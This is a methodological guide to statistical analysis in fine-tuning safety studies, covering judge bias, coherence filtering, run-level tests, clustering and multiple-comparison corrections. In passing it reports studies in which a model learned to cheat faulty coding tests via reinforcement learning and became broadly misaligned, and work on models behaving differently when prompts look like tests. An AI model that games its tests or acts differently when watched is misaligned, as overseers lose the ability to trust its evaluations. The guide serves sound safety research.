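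The same problem can make a model appear emergently misaligned. One group fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on ordinary datasets that included fiction and database queries, then asked it the 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. The judge model, using the standard instructions, marked some of the answers as misaligned. When the group read these answers, it found that many had used the style of the training data where it didn't fit. The model trained on fiction answered a question about the safety of a first scuba dive with a rambling comic monologue, and models trained on structured output replied to personal questions in database code. Another answer wrongly told the user that it was safe to put a metal rod into one hole of an electrical socket. That advice is dangerous, but the group attributed it to lack of knowledge, so it is weak evidence of a broad change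 in the model's character.

The group then gave the judge a description of each training dataset and told it to discount answers that merely imitated the data. The misalignment rates fell, and only traces remained, on some types of question for the finance and fiction datasets. The new rates probably describe each model better, but the judge's instructions now differ between conditions, so its errors may not cancel when the conditions are compared.

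A judge's preference for longer answers can hide a real effect. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulates a comparison of a chatbot's feedback with and without instructions to write plainly. The plain version is better by 1.5 points out of 25, but it is also shorter, and the judge scores longer answers higher. Over 60 items, the judge's scores show a difference of −0.08 points, even though they agree closely with human scores.

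Loss of fluency can instead make a model look more harmful. In experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, the judge often labelled single-character answers unsafe, and measured harmfulness rose with perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to a language model. A mitigation that keeps answers fluent could therefore seem to preserve safety even if it has no effect on harmful content.

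### Cut-offs and incoherent answers

Many studies of emergent misalignment remove incoherent answers. The judge gives each answer two scores from 0 to 100, and an answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) instead uses 50 for alignment and 30 for coherence, so its rates aren't comparable with those of most other studies.

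The choice of cut-off matters because judges tend to use round numbers. In Nadaf's study, more than four-fifths of alignment scores were 20, just below the cut-off, or 30, exactly on it. A slight change in style that moves answers from one score to the other could change the misalignment rate substantially. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) recalculated its results with five cut-offs from 20 to 40. Nearly every run showed less misalignment at each cut-off, though the effect was weaker for the most severely misaligned answers (below 20).

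Removing incoherent answers creates a different problem, because fine-tuning affects which answers are coherent. Suppose two models each answer 500 everyday questions and 500 requests for advice. For both models, 2% of the coherent answers to everyday questions and 18% of the coherent answers to requests for advice are misaligned. Model A is always coherent, but model B produces nonsense for 400 of the everyday questions.

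| Questions | Model A: misaligned / coherent | Model B: misaligned / coherent |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 10 / 500 | 2 / 100 |
| Advice | 90 / 500 | 90 / 500 |
| All | 100 / 1,000 (10.0%) | 92 / 600 (15.3%) |

The filter makes B look 5.3 points worse, even though B gave fewer misaligned answers in total. That gap is about three standard errors if the answers are independent. If B had broken down on 400 requests for advice instead, its rate would have been 28 out of 600, or 4.7%, and it would have looked safer than A.

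*Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in research on misalignment, reports a case of unequal filtering. Two models trained on different kinds of harmless preferences each gave 1,200 answers, of which 918 and 1,039 were coherent. The misalignment rates were 5.9% and 4.5% among coherent answers, but 4.5% and 3.9% when divided by all 1,200 answers. More than half of the original gap therefore comes from the difference in how many answers were coherent.

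Large effects can remain even under the worst assumption about incoherent answers. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* describes new fine-tuned models that were misaligned 40% of the time and coherent 99%, compared with 6% and 69% for earlier ones. Even if every incoherent answer from the earlier models had been misaligned, their rate would have been at most 37%, which is still below the new models' 40%.

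Counting incoherent answers as harmless would make a model that produced only nonsense score as perfectly safe. A better approach is to report how many answers each condition lost, and to give the rate among all answers beside the rate among coherent ones, as *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) does. Researchers can also compare the models only on questions that both answered coherently. In the invented example, each model gives 92 misaligned answers to those 600 questions, and the false gap disappears. This works because coherence in the example depends only on the type of question. It would fail if a model gave incoherent answers mainly to questions it would otherwise have answered harmfully.

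How a study counts refusals can also change its misalignment rate. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) drops answers for which its judge returns "refusal" instead of a number, while *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* counts refusals as aligned. Under the first rule, more refusals shrink the denominator, so a model's misalignment rate can rise even if it gives no more misaligned answers.

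### Several judges and human labels

Averaging several judges reduces the biases specific to each. The judges should come from different developers, because Anand found that open-weight judges disagreed about twice as much across model families as within them. But a judge that performs badly adds little. Nikkumbh and colleagues tried three alternatives to Qwen3Guard, and each agreed with less than 80% of their labels for Korean answers.

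Averaging can't remove a bias that the judges share. Arawjo shows this with 860 real essays by students learning English, divided among four topics. Six judges from six providers scored the essays, and their average agreed well with human scores (a kappa of 0.66, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A test on the judges' scores found a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but a test on trained human raters' scores for the same essays found no significant difference (p = 0.47).

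Checking only disputed answers is not enough. *Beyond Creed* (2026) used two judges, which agreed on 83.8% of 4,408 answers, and sent disagreements and borderline cases to a human reviewer. This corrects many labels, but it misses any answer that both judges confidently mislabel.

A random sample of human labels can reveal shared errors and correct for them. The method that Arawjo recommends, prediction-powered inference, estimates the judge's error on the labelled answers and adjusts the result for the rest. In its simplest form, for two models that answer the same prompts,

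corrected gap = judge's gap on the unlabelled prompts + (human gap − judge's gap) on the labelled prompts.

Suppose the judge's labels show a gap of 12 points on 440 prompts. On another 100 prompts, the gap is 13 points by the judge's labels and 8 by human labels. The corrected gap is 12 + (8 − 13) = 7 points. If the standard error is 2.3 points for the 12-point gap and 3 for the correction, the standard error of the corrected gap is √(2.3² + 3²), or about 3.8 points. Its 95% interval runs from just below zero to about 14 points, whereas the judge's labels alone give 7 to 17. The corrected interval accounts for chance variation in the prompts and labels but not for variation between training runs, so studies with several runs per condition should spread the human labels over all of them.

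The value of the judge's labels depends on how well they track human ones. If ρ is the correlation between the two, n the number of human labels per condition and N the total number of answers per condition, Arawjo gives the equivalent number of human labels as

n / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)].

With 30 human labels, 300 answers and a ρ² of 0.4, the effective sample size is about 47. Arawjo advises against using a judge whose ρ² is below 0.2, and recommends at least 30 human labels per condition. The answers that people label must be a random sample, and the researcher must not have used them to improve the judge's instructions. For a paired comparison, people need to label both models' answers to the same prompts.

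The correction is needed even when agreement is high. In Arawjo's simulations, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 on yes-or-no labels could produce false positives about 37% of the time when its bias differed between conditions.

Shen and colleagues instead correct the rate using the judge's TPR and FPR. The simplest version rearranges the earlier formula to θ = (q − FPR)/(TPR − FPR). This estimate becomes unstable when few human labels are available, so they restrict both error rates to plausible ranges, which adds a little bias but reduces variance. They estimate the error rates for the specific model being tested, and a comparison needs separate estimates for each condition. In the case where false-positive rates of 1% and 7% produced a 5-point gap between two equally safe models, correcting both models with the average of the two rates would widen the gap to about 6 points, given a TPR of 85%.

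Human labellers should see the answers in random order, without knowing which condition produced each one. If fine-tuning leaves an obvious style, they may still guess the condition, but blinding at least prevents them from relying on a stated one. Having more than one person label the answers shows how reliable the human labels are.

Researchers should also score all conditions in one batch with the same version of the judge. *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge* warns that the commercial models used as judges can disappear, and if a provider updates one between batches, conditions in different batches are scored by different versions.

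Reporting results separately for each judge lets readers see which conclusions depend on the choice of judge. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), which tests a way of reversing emergent misalignment, reports every main comparison in its medical and financial experiments under three judges. For one comparison, it claims equivalence (that any difference is negligible) under only two judges, because the third judge's scores showed a small but significant difference of 0.6 points. The paper also set in advance the rule for adopting its main judge, which limits the freedom to pick a judge after seeing the results.

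## Choosing a statistical test that matches the design

Once the judge has labelled the answers, each row of the study's data lists one answer's condition, training run, prompt and label. Different tests can give widely different p-values for the same data because they account for different sources of random variation. The simplest valid way to compare two conditions is to average the labels within each run, then compare those averages between conditions. More complex tests can also account for the choice of prompts or combine several base models, but none of them makes up for having only two or three runs.

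### One number per training run

A t-test on run averages starts with one harmfulness rate per run. With S runs in each condition,

t = (mean rate for A − mean rate for B) / √(s²_A/S + s²_B/S),

where s² is the variance of the run rates within a condition. If runs vary about equally in both conditions, t has 2S − 2 degrees of freedom, the number of independent pieces of information behind the estimate of variance. With few degrees of freedom, a result must be many standard errors from zero to be significant. In the opening section's invented example, three runs on dataset A had rates of 50%, 44% and 47%, and three on dataset B had 42.5%, 47.5% and 45%. That gives t = 2/2.25 = 0.89 and a p-value of about 0.42.

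The test assumes that the runs are independent and that their rates are roughly normally distributed, but three runs are too few to check this. Answers within a run don't need to be independent, because the test uses only each run's average.

The main limitation of a test based on the scatter among runs is that every run answers the same prompts. The scatter therefore does not include ω², the variance across prompts in the difference between conditions. With the values used for planning, five runs per condition and 440 prompts, the false positive rate for a claim about harmful requests in general would be about 7% instead of 5%. If the runs answered only eight questions, 50 times each, it would be about 50%. Researchers can correct for the missing variance by adding ω²/N to the squared standard error, where N is the number of prompts, or they can limit the claim to the questions they used.

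A permutation test does not assume normality. If the dataset makes no difference, the labels A and B on the runs are arbitrary. The researcher reassigns the labels in every possible way and counts how often the difference between the averages is at least as large as the observed one, in either direction. There are 20 ways to assign three A's and three B's to six runs. In the invented example, ten of these give a difference of 2 points or more, so the p-value is 0.50.

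A two-sided permutation test with three runs per condition can never reach p = 0.05. Six runs can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways. Even if every run on A had complied more often than every run on B, the observed split and its mirror image would be two of those 20, for a p-value of 0.10. A t-test can reach 0.05, but only because it assumes that compliance rates are normally distributed across runs.

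Some studies use each of S seeds once in each condition, which allows a paired test on the S differences. The permutation version reverses the signs of the differences in all 2^S possible ways.

| Runs per condition | Multiplier for a 95% interval, unpaired | Multiplier, paired by seed | Smallest two-sided permutation p-value, unpaired | Smallest p-value, paired by seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.30 | 12.71 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
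| 3 | 2.78 | 4.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2.45 | 3.18 | 0.029 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 2.78 | 0.008 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 2.23 | 2.57 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

Pairing runs by seed halves the degrees of freedom, so it narrows the confidence interval only if the correlation between paired runs exceeds about 0.3 with five seeds or about 0.5 with three.

Jose and Stastny (2026) used the unpaired permutation test in *Shallow Beliefs*, a safety study. They trained Llama-3.3-70B by reinforcement learning on coding problems with faulty tests, and it learned to cheat and became broadly misaligned. They tried to prevent the misalignment by first training the model on synthetic documents that presented such cheating as acceptable, but this made it worse. Misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without them. Of the 126 ways to pick four runs out of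 nine, only the observed one gives a gap this large, so the p-value is 1/126, or 0.008.

Jose and Stastny compute the error bars in their main figure from pooled evaluation samples. They acknowledge that these error bars can understate the variation between runs, and they add intervals based on runs. But all four runs with the documents appear to start from a single document-trained model. If so, the p-value accounts for chance in the reinforcement learning but not in the document training, which is the treatment being tested.

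*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which trains language models on random rewards, uses the paired version. It averages the checkpoints within each phase of a run before comparing seeds, so checkpoints aren't counted as replicates. For yes-or-no outcomes, the paper also shows that if none of eight runs succeeds, the 95% interval for the true success rate still extends to 1 − 0.025^(1/8), or 37%. The same limit applies when none of eight fine-tuning runs becomes misaligned.

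A sign test is cruder still, because it uses only the direction of each run's change, not its size. It also needs at least six runs to give p < 0.05. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* applied it to methods that train a model to answer consistently. Under one method, misalignment fell in 19 of 20 runs, which would be very unlikely if rises and falls were equally common (p = 0.00004). Under another, it fell in 16 of 21 (p = 0.027).

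### Paired and clustered standard errors

When each condition has only one run, the data support a comparison of two checkpoints. For this, Miller recommends taking the difference d between the two models' scores on each of the n prompts and calculating

SE = √(variance of d / n).

Pairing the two models' scores by prompt reduces the variance of the estimated difference, compared with treating the scores as unrelated. The reduction is twice the covariance between the models' expected scores, divided by the number of prompts. If the scores have no randomness within a prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls by half. Miller reports a reduction of a third for that example, from 1/6 to 1/9, but the paper's formula gives a reduction from 1/6 to 1/12.

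For example, checkpoints A and B in the opening section complied with 220 and 187 of 440 requests, and the standard error of the difference was 3.4 points. Suppose that only A complied with 63 of the requests and only B complied with another 30. The paired standard error is then 2.2 points. McNemar's test, a common alternative for yes-or-no labels, uses only those 93 requests to check whether a 63–30 split is compatible with each checkpoint having a 50% chance of being the one that complied.

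If the prompts come in related groups, the paired formula needs another change. The researcher subtracts the overall average from each difference, adds up the results within each group, squares each group's total, sums the squares, takes the root and divides by n:

SE_clustered = (1/n) × √[Σ_groups (Σ_prompts (d − average d))²].

Differences within a group that have the same sign add up before their sum is squared, which makes the standard error larger. If the differences are unrelated, they tend to cancel, and the standard error is close to the ordinary one.

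Miller measured how much clustering changes the standard errors of individual Anthropic models' scores. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error was 0.44 when the questions were treated as independent and 1.34 when they were clustered by passage, a ratio of 3.05. The questions were therefore as informative as about 1,030 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which has the same maths problems in several languages, and 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test. The ratio for a safety benchmark built from jailbreak templates or risk categories could fall anywhere in this range, so researchers should calculate both standard errors.

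How much precision a paired test gains depends on where the noise comes from. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which is variation in a model's answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of two typical models needed a difference of 11 points for significance. Either pairing the questions or averaging repeated answers reduced this to 8 points, and doing both reduced it to between 2 and 4. Once questions are paired, prediction noise is usually larger than data noise, so averaging repeated answers helps more than one might expect.

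Measuring only one kind of noise can mislead. Suppose two models each answer a given question the same way every time, and one gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right while the other gets 52. Repeating the test would show no variation, but a different set of 100 questions could easily reverse the order.

Wang counts the training seed as a possible source of prediction noise, but averaging answers from one trained model does not reduce the noise from the seed. In one example, two training runs started from the same checkpoint and were tested on software repair at intervals. The paired difference was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per question, and 3.5 after averaging over five successive checkpoints. The larger figure is strong evidence that those two runs differ, but not that the two ways of training do.

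Standard tools make it easier to compare checkpoints than fine-tuning datasets. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a Python library, offers paired permutation tests, McNemar's test and a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters. Its input table has columns for the item, model, score and repeated sample, but none for the training run, so its tests compare two models rather than the datasets used to fine-tune them.

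### Why a handful of clusters gives standard errors that are too small

A natural next step is to keep every answer in the analysis and cluster by training run. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists by MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, states that it never makes sense to cluster at a finer level than the one at which treatment is assigned, which in a fine-tuning study is the run. The formula is the same as for groups of prompts. It works well with many runs, but fine-tuning studies rarely have many.

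Clustered standard errors come out too small when each condition has few runs because they are computed from residuals, the gaps between each answer's score and its condition's average. That average comes from the same runs, so the runs lie closer to it than to the true average. With one run per condition, the average is the run's own, so its residuals sum to zero and the clustered standard error is exactly zero. With S runs of equal size per condition, the estimated variance is, on average, (S − 1)/S of what it should be. A bootstrap that resamples runs underestimates the variance by the same factor.

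If a researcher also uses the multiplier of 1.96, which assumes a well-estimated standard error, two equally safe recipes will appear significantly different in about 30% of studies with two runs per condition, 18% with three, 12% with five and 8% with ten. Most software applies a small correction and a larger multiplier, which reduces the rates for three and five runs to about 8% and 7%.

Those figures assume equal numbers of runs in each condition. *Cluster-Robust Inference* warns that if only one cluster receives the treatment, the standard error can easily be too small by a factor of five or more, however many untreated clusters there are. The problem is just as bad when there are very few controls, as in a study with twenty runs on harmful data and one control run.

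No number of clusters is always safe, since 20 can be adequate when clusters are similar and 200 can be too few when they are not. The guide therefore rejects the common claim that 50 is enough, and recommends the jackknife and the wild cluster bootstrap. The jackknife leaves out one cluster at a time and measures how much the estimate changes. With few clusters, it usually gives larger, more reliable standard errors. If leaving out a run makes the comparison impossible, as when that run is the only one in its condition, the original standard error isn't credible either. The wild cluster bootstrap creates artificial datasets by randomly reversing the signs of whole clusters of residuals.

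Qiu measured how badly ordinary cluster resampling can fail. For 100 maths problems from ten templates, nominal 95% intervals computed by resampling the templates contained the true score 85% of the time. That rate was 53% for 40 programming tasks from two code repositories and zero for 40 tasks from a single repository. Intervals that used a variance estimate from outside the evaluated set contained the true score at least 93% of the time in these cases. A group with only two or three runs per condition can similarly take σ_run from its earlier experiments.

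### Resampling runs and prompts together

A claim that a recipe is less safe on harmful requests in general has to allow for chance in both the runs and the prompts. Sellam and colleagues developed the Multi-Bootstrap for this purpose. It starts from a table of scores with one row per prompt and one column per run:

1. Draw as many prompts as the table contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
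2. Draw the runs in the same way.
3. Average the scores of the chosen runs on the chosen prompts for each condition, and take the difference.
4. Repeat about 1,000 times. The spread of the differences estimates the standard error.

In each resample, the researcher uses the same draw of prompts for both conditions. If the runs form pairs, for example because both runs in a pair start from the same pretrained checkpoint, the researcher draws the two runs together. If the runs are unrelated, the researcher draws them separately for each condition. Where several fine-tuning runs share one pretraining run, the researcher resamples pretraining runs and averages the fine-tuning runs within each.

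Sellam and colleagues tested two ways to reduce gender bias in BERT, using 25 pretraining runs and sentences about 60 occupations. Both trained on text with gendered pronouns swapped, one from the start of pretraining and the other only in an extra stage at the end. The bias score, a correlation with real employment statistics, was 0.064 lower for training from the start. Resampling only the runs gave a p-value of 0.005, and resampling only the occupations gave 0.053. Resampling both gave 0.132. A researcher who considered only the runs would have announced a clear improvement that the full analysis doesn't support. (These p-values are one-sided, since they are the share of resampled differences that point the other way.)

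The method is mathematically guaranteed to work only with large numbers of both prompts and runs. With one run per condition, step 2 draws the same run every time and adds no variation. With three runs, there are only ten distinct combinations to draw, and the estimated variance from runs is a third too small. Resampling both prompts and runs also overstates the noise from single answers, which can offset this shortfall in a small evaluation but not in one with thousands of prompts.

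*Cluster-Robust Inference* also describes two-way clustering, which reaches a similar result by formula. The method adds the variance clustered by run to the variance clustered by prompt, then subtracts the variance clustered by each combination of run and prompt, because the sum counts it twice. It also needs many runs and many prompts.

### Mixed-effects logistic models

A mixed-effects model describes every answer with one equation and estimates each source of variation from the data. For yes-or-no labels, the usual form is

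log[p/(1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁ × condition + u_run + v_prompt + w_prompt × condition,

where p is the probability of compliance and condition is 0 for B and 1 for A. β₁ is the effect of interest. The terms u, v and w are random effects, which the model treats as draws from normal distributions and summarises by their variances. They correspond to the parts r, b and d of the earlier model of a score. On this scale, a rise in compliance from 42.5% to 50% is a β₁ of 0.30.

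The runs have to be random effects (u_run). Each run belongs to only one condition, so a model with a separate constant for every run could not estimate the effect of the condition. Leaving out u_run is worse, because the model then treats each condition's runs as one large run. Leaving out w_prompt assumes that the dataset affects every request equally.

Such a model can handle unequal numbers of answers, several base models and additional factors such as temperature in a single analysis. However, it requires more assumptions and can fail in more ways. If the true standard deviation between runs is 2 points, and three runs per condition each answer 440 prompts once, a standard estimate of the between-run variance will be zero in about one study in six. The analysis then ignores variation between runs, and its p-value is close to that of the answer-level test.

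A between-model variance estimate near zero is, by itself, weak evidence that effects are consistent across models. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) fitted a linear mixed model to results from ten language models and cited a between-model variance of 0.001 as a sign of consistent effects. But the standard error of that variance was 0.028, so the data don't rule out a variance many times larger.

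Random effects also have to match the claim. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) studied whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. It had 840 trials but only 20 items, so it used a test on item averages as its main analysis and clustered and mixed-effects logistic models as checks. That is a sensible choice with 20 clusters. But the mixed model had random intercepts only for items, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary if someone repeated the post-training.

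Logistic models also have difficulty when a model produces no harmful outcomes. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a safety test for models that use tools, fitted a logistic regression with a separate constant for each model. Three models had no harmful outcomes, so no finite constant fitted them and the regression had to exclude them, leaving 27. Likewise, if a mitigation eliminates harmful answers in every run, β₁ has no finite estimate, even though the result is clear. A permutation test on run averages does not have this problem.

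### Two seeds and twelve models

Schreiber and Goldstein produced one of the largest sets of repeated fine-tuning runs for emergent misalignment, and their conclusion depends on the choice of statistical test. They used twelve open models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS families, ranging from 4 billion to 671 billion weights. They trained each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and, separately, on 5,400 examples of secure code, using seeds 100 and 200, and then ran the test described in the opening section, which uses 240 unfinished sentences.

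For each seed, the study subtracted the insecure model's average score from the secure model's and applied a t-test to the individual completions, up to 720 per model. It classed misalignment as consistent if the gap was significant with both seeds. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B met this standard, giving the headline result of "only 2 of 12". Nadaf cites this result as evidence that the phenomenon is far less universal than the original finding suggested.

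A test that treats completions as independent gives a p-value that applies only to the pair of checkpoints being compared. A test of the fine-tuning recipe uses one data point per seed, the gap between the two conditions. With two seeds, the standard error of the mean gap is half the distance between the two gaps, and the t-test has one degree of freedom.

| Model | Gap, seed 100 | Gap, seed 200 | Seeds with a significant gap, by completion | t, by seed | p, by seed |
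|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 | Both | 5.5 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | Both | 11.7 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29 | One | 3.8 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06 | One | 2.9 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00 | One | 2.0 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.29 | 0.24 | Neither | 10.6 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.22 | 0.18 | Neither | 10.0 | 0.06 |

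No model's gap is significant at the 0.05 level (Qwen3-235B's p-value rounds to 0.05 but is 0.054). DeepSeek-V3.1 has an average gap of 3.7 points, with a 95% interval from −4.9 to 12.4, and the upper end is larger than any gap possible on a ten-point scale. To reach significance, the gaps from the two seeds must differ by less than about 16% of their average. Two small models with tiny gaps come closer to significance than DeepSeek-V3.1 because their two seeds happened to give similar gaps. Two seeds are too few to establish whether any single model has a real gap.

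This is not evidence that the effect is absent. A gap of 3 or 4 points in both attempts is hard to attribute to luck, because most of the other models varied little between seeds. The seed-level test can't take the other models' variation into account because it is run on each model separately.

The rule of requiring significance with both seeds produces few false positives but misses many real effects. In the earlier example, where 34% of single comparisons between equally safe datasets were significant, only about 6% of pairs would be significant in the same direction. However, if a test has a 50% chance of detecting a model's misalignment with one seed, it has only about a 25% chance of detecting it with both. "Two of twelve" therefore probably understates how many of these models are susceptible.

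Some of the tests also had little power. The gap of 1.34 points for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had a p-value of 0.205, which implies a standard error of about 1 point. With 720 scores per model on a ten-point scale, the standard error can't exceed about 0.27, so this test must have used far fewer scores. Schreiber and Goldstein left out completions flagged as code, which probably explains the missing scores. Llama-3.1-8B has a result for only one seed, so it could not have counted as consistent.

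Pooling across models makes better use of the data. Eleven models have gaps for both seeds. If the variation between seeds is similar in all of them, pooling the eleven pairs gives a standard deviation of 0.53 points for a single gap, with eleven degrees of freedom instead of one. An average of two seeds then has a 95% interval of about ±0.8 points. DeepSeek-V3.1, its base version, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-235B all have average gaps larger than that, so the number of models whose interval excludes zero rises from two to four.

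The assumption of similar variation is doubtful, though. GPT-OSS-20B also passes the threshold, but in the opposite direction, scoring 0.97 points better after insecure code. Its gaps had standard errors of about 1 point from the completions alone, so the pooled figure overstates the precision of its result. The same is true for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, while the evidence for the other three models is stronger.

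The pooled data also show that models differ in susceptibility. With the variation between seeds subtracted, the gaps have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points across models, more than twice the variation between seeds within a model. This supports Schreiber and Goldstein's broader claim that the effect depends on the model, though the seeds don't show which side of a threshold each model falls on.

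The estimate of insecure code's average effect uses one number per model, its average gap. The mean of the twelve gaps is 0.72 points, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 1.49 (p = 0.06). Much of that average comes from DeepSeek-V3.1, and models from one family are not fully independent, so even this interval is probably too narrow.

When some models have much more precise results than others, random-effects pooling gives each a weight of 1/(SE² + τ²), where SE is the standard error of the model's estimated effect and τ² is the variance of the true effect between models. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) used this method to combine differences between fine-tuned and control models across architectures. The standard errors should include variation between runs. If each model has only one run, that variation ends up in τ² instead.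 The average remains usable, but readers can't tell whether a model's large effect reflects real susceptibility or chance variation between runs.

### Which test fits which claim

The tests in this table all take the judge's labels as given.

| Claim | Design | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| These two checkpoints differ on these prompts | One run per condition, repeated answers | Compare averages, counting only the noise between repeated answers |
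| These two checkpoints differ on requests of this kind | One run per condition, same prompts | Paired standard error or McNemar's test; paired and clustered if prompts are related |
| Two recipes differ | One run per condition | None from the study's own data; compare the gap with an outside estimate of σ_run |
| Two recipes differ on these prompts | Three or more separate runs per condition | t-test on run averages; permutation test from four runs |
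| Two recipes differ on these prompts | Each seed used in both conditions | Paired t-test on run averages; sign-reversal test from six seeds |
| Two recipes differ on requests of this kind | Three to about ten runs per condition, many prompts | t-test on run averages, with ω²/N added to the squared standard error |
| Two recipes differ on requests of this kind | More than about ten runs per condition, many prompts | Multi-Bootstrap, two-way clustering or mixed-effects model |
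| A recipe produces a behaviour in a certain share of runs | Several runs, each scored yes or no | Exact binomial interval, counting runs |
| A kind of data affects models in general | Several base models, one or more runs of each | t-test on one gap per model, or random-effects pooling |

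## Correcting for many comparisons and for selective reporting

A valid test at the 0.05 level gives a false positive in about one of every twenty comparisons where no difference exists. Most fine-tuning studies make more than one comparison, because researchers try several benchmarks, break the results down by type of harm and look at more than one checkpoint. If they report only the significant differences, a reader can't tell a real effect from a false positive that turned up among many comparisons.

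### Counting the tests in a study

If no real differences exist, the probability of at least one false positive in m independent tests at the 5% significance level is 1 − 0.95^m, which is 34% for eight tests and 64% for twenty. Statisticians call this probability the family-wise error rate, and the set of tests a family.

The number of tests grows by multiplication. A study with two mitigations and a control has three pairs of conditions. Four benchmarks, two temperatures and two judges turn these into 48 comparisons, and a second cut-off for what counts as misaligned makes 96. Many of these comparisons reuse the same answers, so the tests are correlated and the formula overstates the risk, which is still well above 5%. Schreiber and Goldstein's twelve models, two seeds and roughly eight checkpoints per run allow 192 comparisons of insecure with secure code on the overall score. If there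 were no real effect, about ten of these would be significant. Testing each of their benchmark's eight misalignment categories separately would make 1,536 comparisons.

A sensible rule is that a family of tests should include every test that could have led to the same claim, which may not be every test in the paper. If a significant result in any of eight harm categories would have led to the claim "dataset A weakens safety", the family contains eight tests, even if the paper reports only one. Chandrahas applied this rule to a published table of nine language models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The ranking has only eight gaps between neighbouring models, but it implies a comparison of every pair, so Chandrahas corrected for all 36 pairs. After the correction, three of the eight gaps were not significant. *MoE–LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation* (2026), a comparison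 of fine-tuning methods, likewise corrects for all 28 pairs of its eight systems. Correcting only for a shortlist of the best systems would have made the size of the family depend on the results.

### Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, showed that a researcher can relax this threshold after each significant result and still keep the family-wise error rate at or below 5%. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed instead limiting the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant.

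Both procedures sort the m p-values from smallest to largest. Holm's threshold for the i-th smallest is 0.05/(m − i + 1), and Benjamini and Hochberg's is 0.05 × i/m. Suppose a researcher compares two datasets in eight harm categories and gets the p-values in this table.

| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
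| 3 | 0.021 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| 4 | 0.034 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
| 6 | 0.31 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| 8 | 0.77 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without correction, four categories are significant. Holm's procedure starts with the smallest p-value, 0.004, which is below its threshold. The next, 0.011, is above its threshold of 0.0071, so the procedure stops there and only the first category is significant.

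The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure starts at the bottom of the table and moves up until it reaches a p-value at or below its threshold. The values from 0.77 to 0.021 are all above their thresholds, but 0.011 is below 0.0125, so that category and the one above it are significant. The procedure can also count a category as significant when its p-value is above its own threshold. If the fourth value had been 0.024 instead of 0.034, the top four categories would all have been significant, including the one at 0.021.

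Holm's procedure works with any valid p-values, whether or not the tests are independent, and it never finds fewer effects than Bonferroni's. In one of Holm's examples, four of ten effects are very large, two are moderate, and four are zero. Bonferroni's correction has a 44% chance of detecting both moderate effects, and Holm's procedure has a 57% chance. Benjamini and Hochberg's original proof assumes independent tests, though later work extended it to many kinds of positively correlated tests.

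When no effect in the family is real, the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate, because every significant result is then false. When some effects are real, the false discovery rate is usually lower, so controlling it allows a more lenient threshold. Benjamini and Hochberg illustrate this with a trial that compared two heart attack treatments on 15 clinical outcomes. The p-value for the reduction in hospital deaths was 0.0095, the fourth smallest of the 15. It missed Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0033 but met the threshold of 0.013 that their procedure sets for the fourth-smallest p-value.

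The choice of correction can also determine whether a result is significant in research on language models. *ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether models go beyond what the user asked for, tested how nine sets of scores correlate across 16 models. One of its own three scores correlated significantly with three of six existing benchmarks before correction and under Benjamini–Hochberg, but with none under Holm.

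### Missed harms and false alarms

Benjamini and Hochberg recommend controlling the family-wise error rate when a single false positive could make the overall conclusion wrong. For example, a study might compare ten mitigations with a standard method and recommend one that did significantly better. They consider the false discovery rate better suited to screening, where researchers follow up every promising result and too many false leads would waste their effort.

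In safety work, the choice also depends on what people would do with a significant result. If the test asks whether fine-tuning made a model more harmful, a false positive causes an unnecessary investigation, while a missed effect may put a harmful model into use. Correction makes missed effects more common. A study with an 80% chance of detecting an effect in a single test has only about a 53% chance under Bonferroni's threshold for eight tests. Drug safety monitoring involves the same trade-off. *JSM 2017 type 1 error control* (2017), a set of slides, quotes an international guideline for clinical trials under which adjustment for multiple tests is acceptable but missed effects are "usually of more concern".

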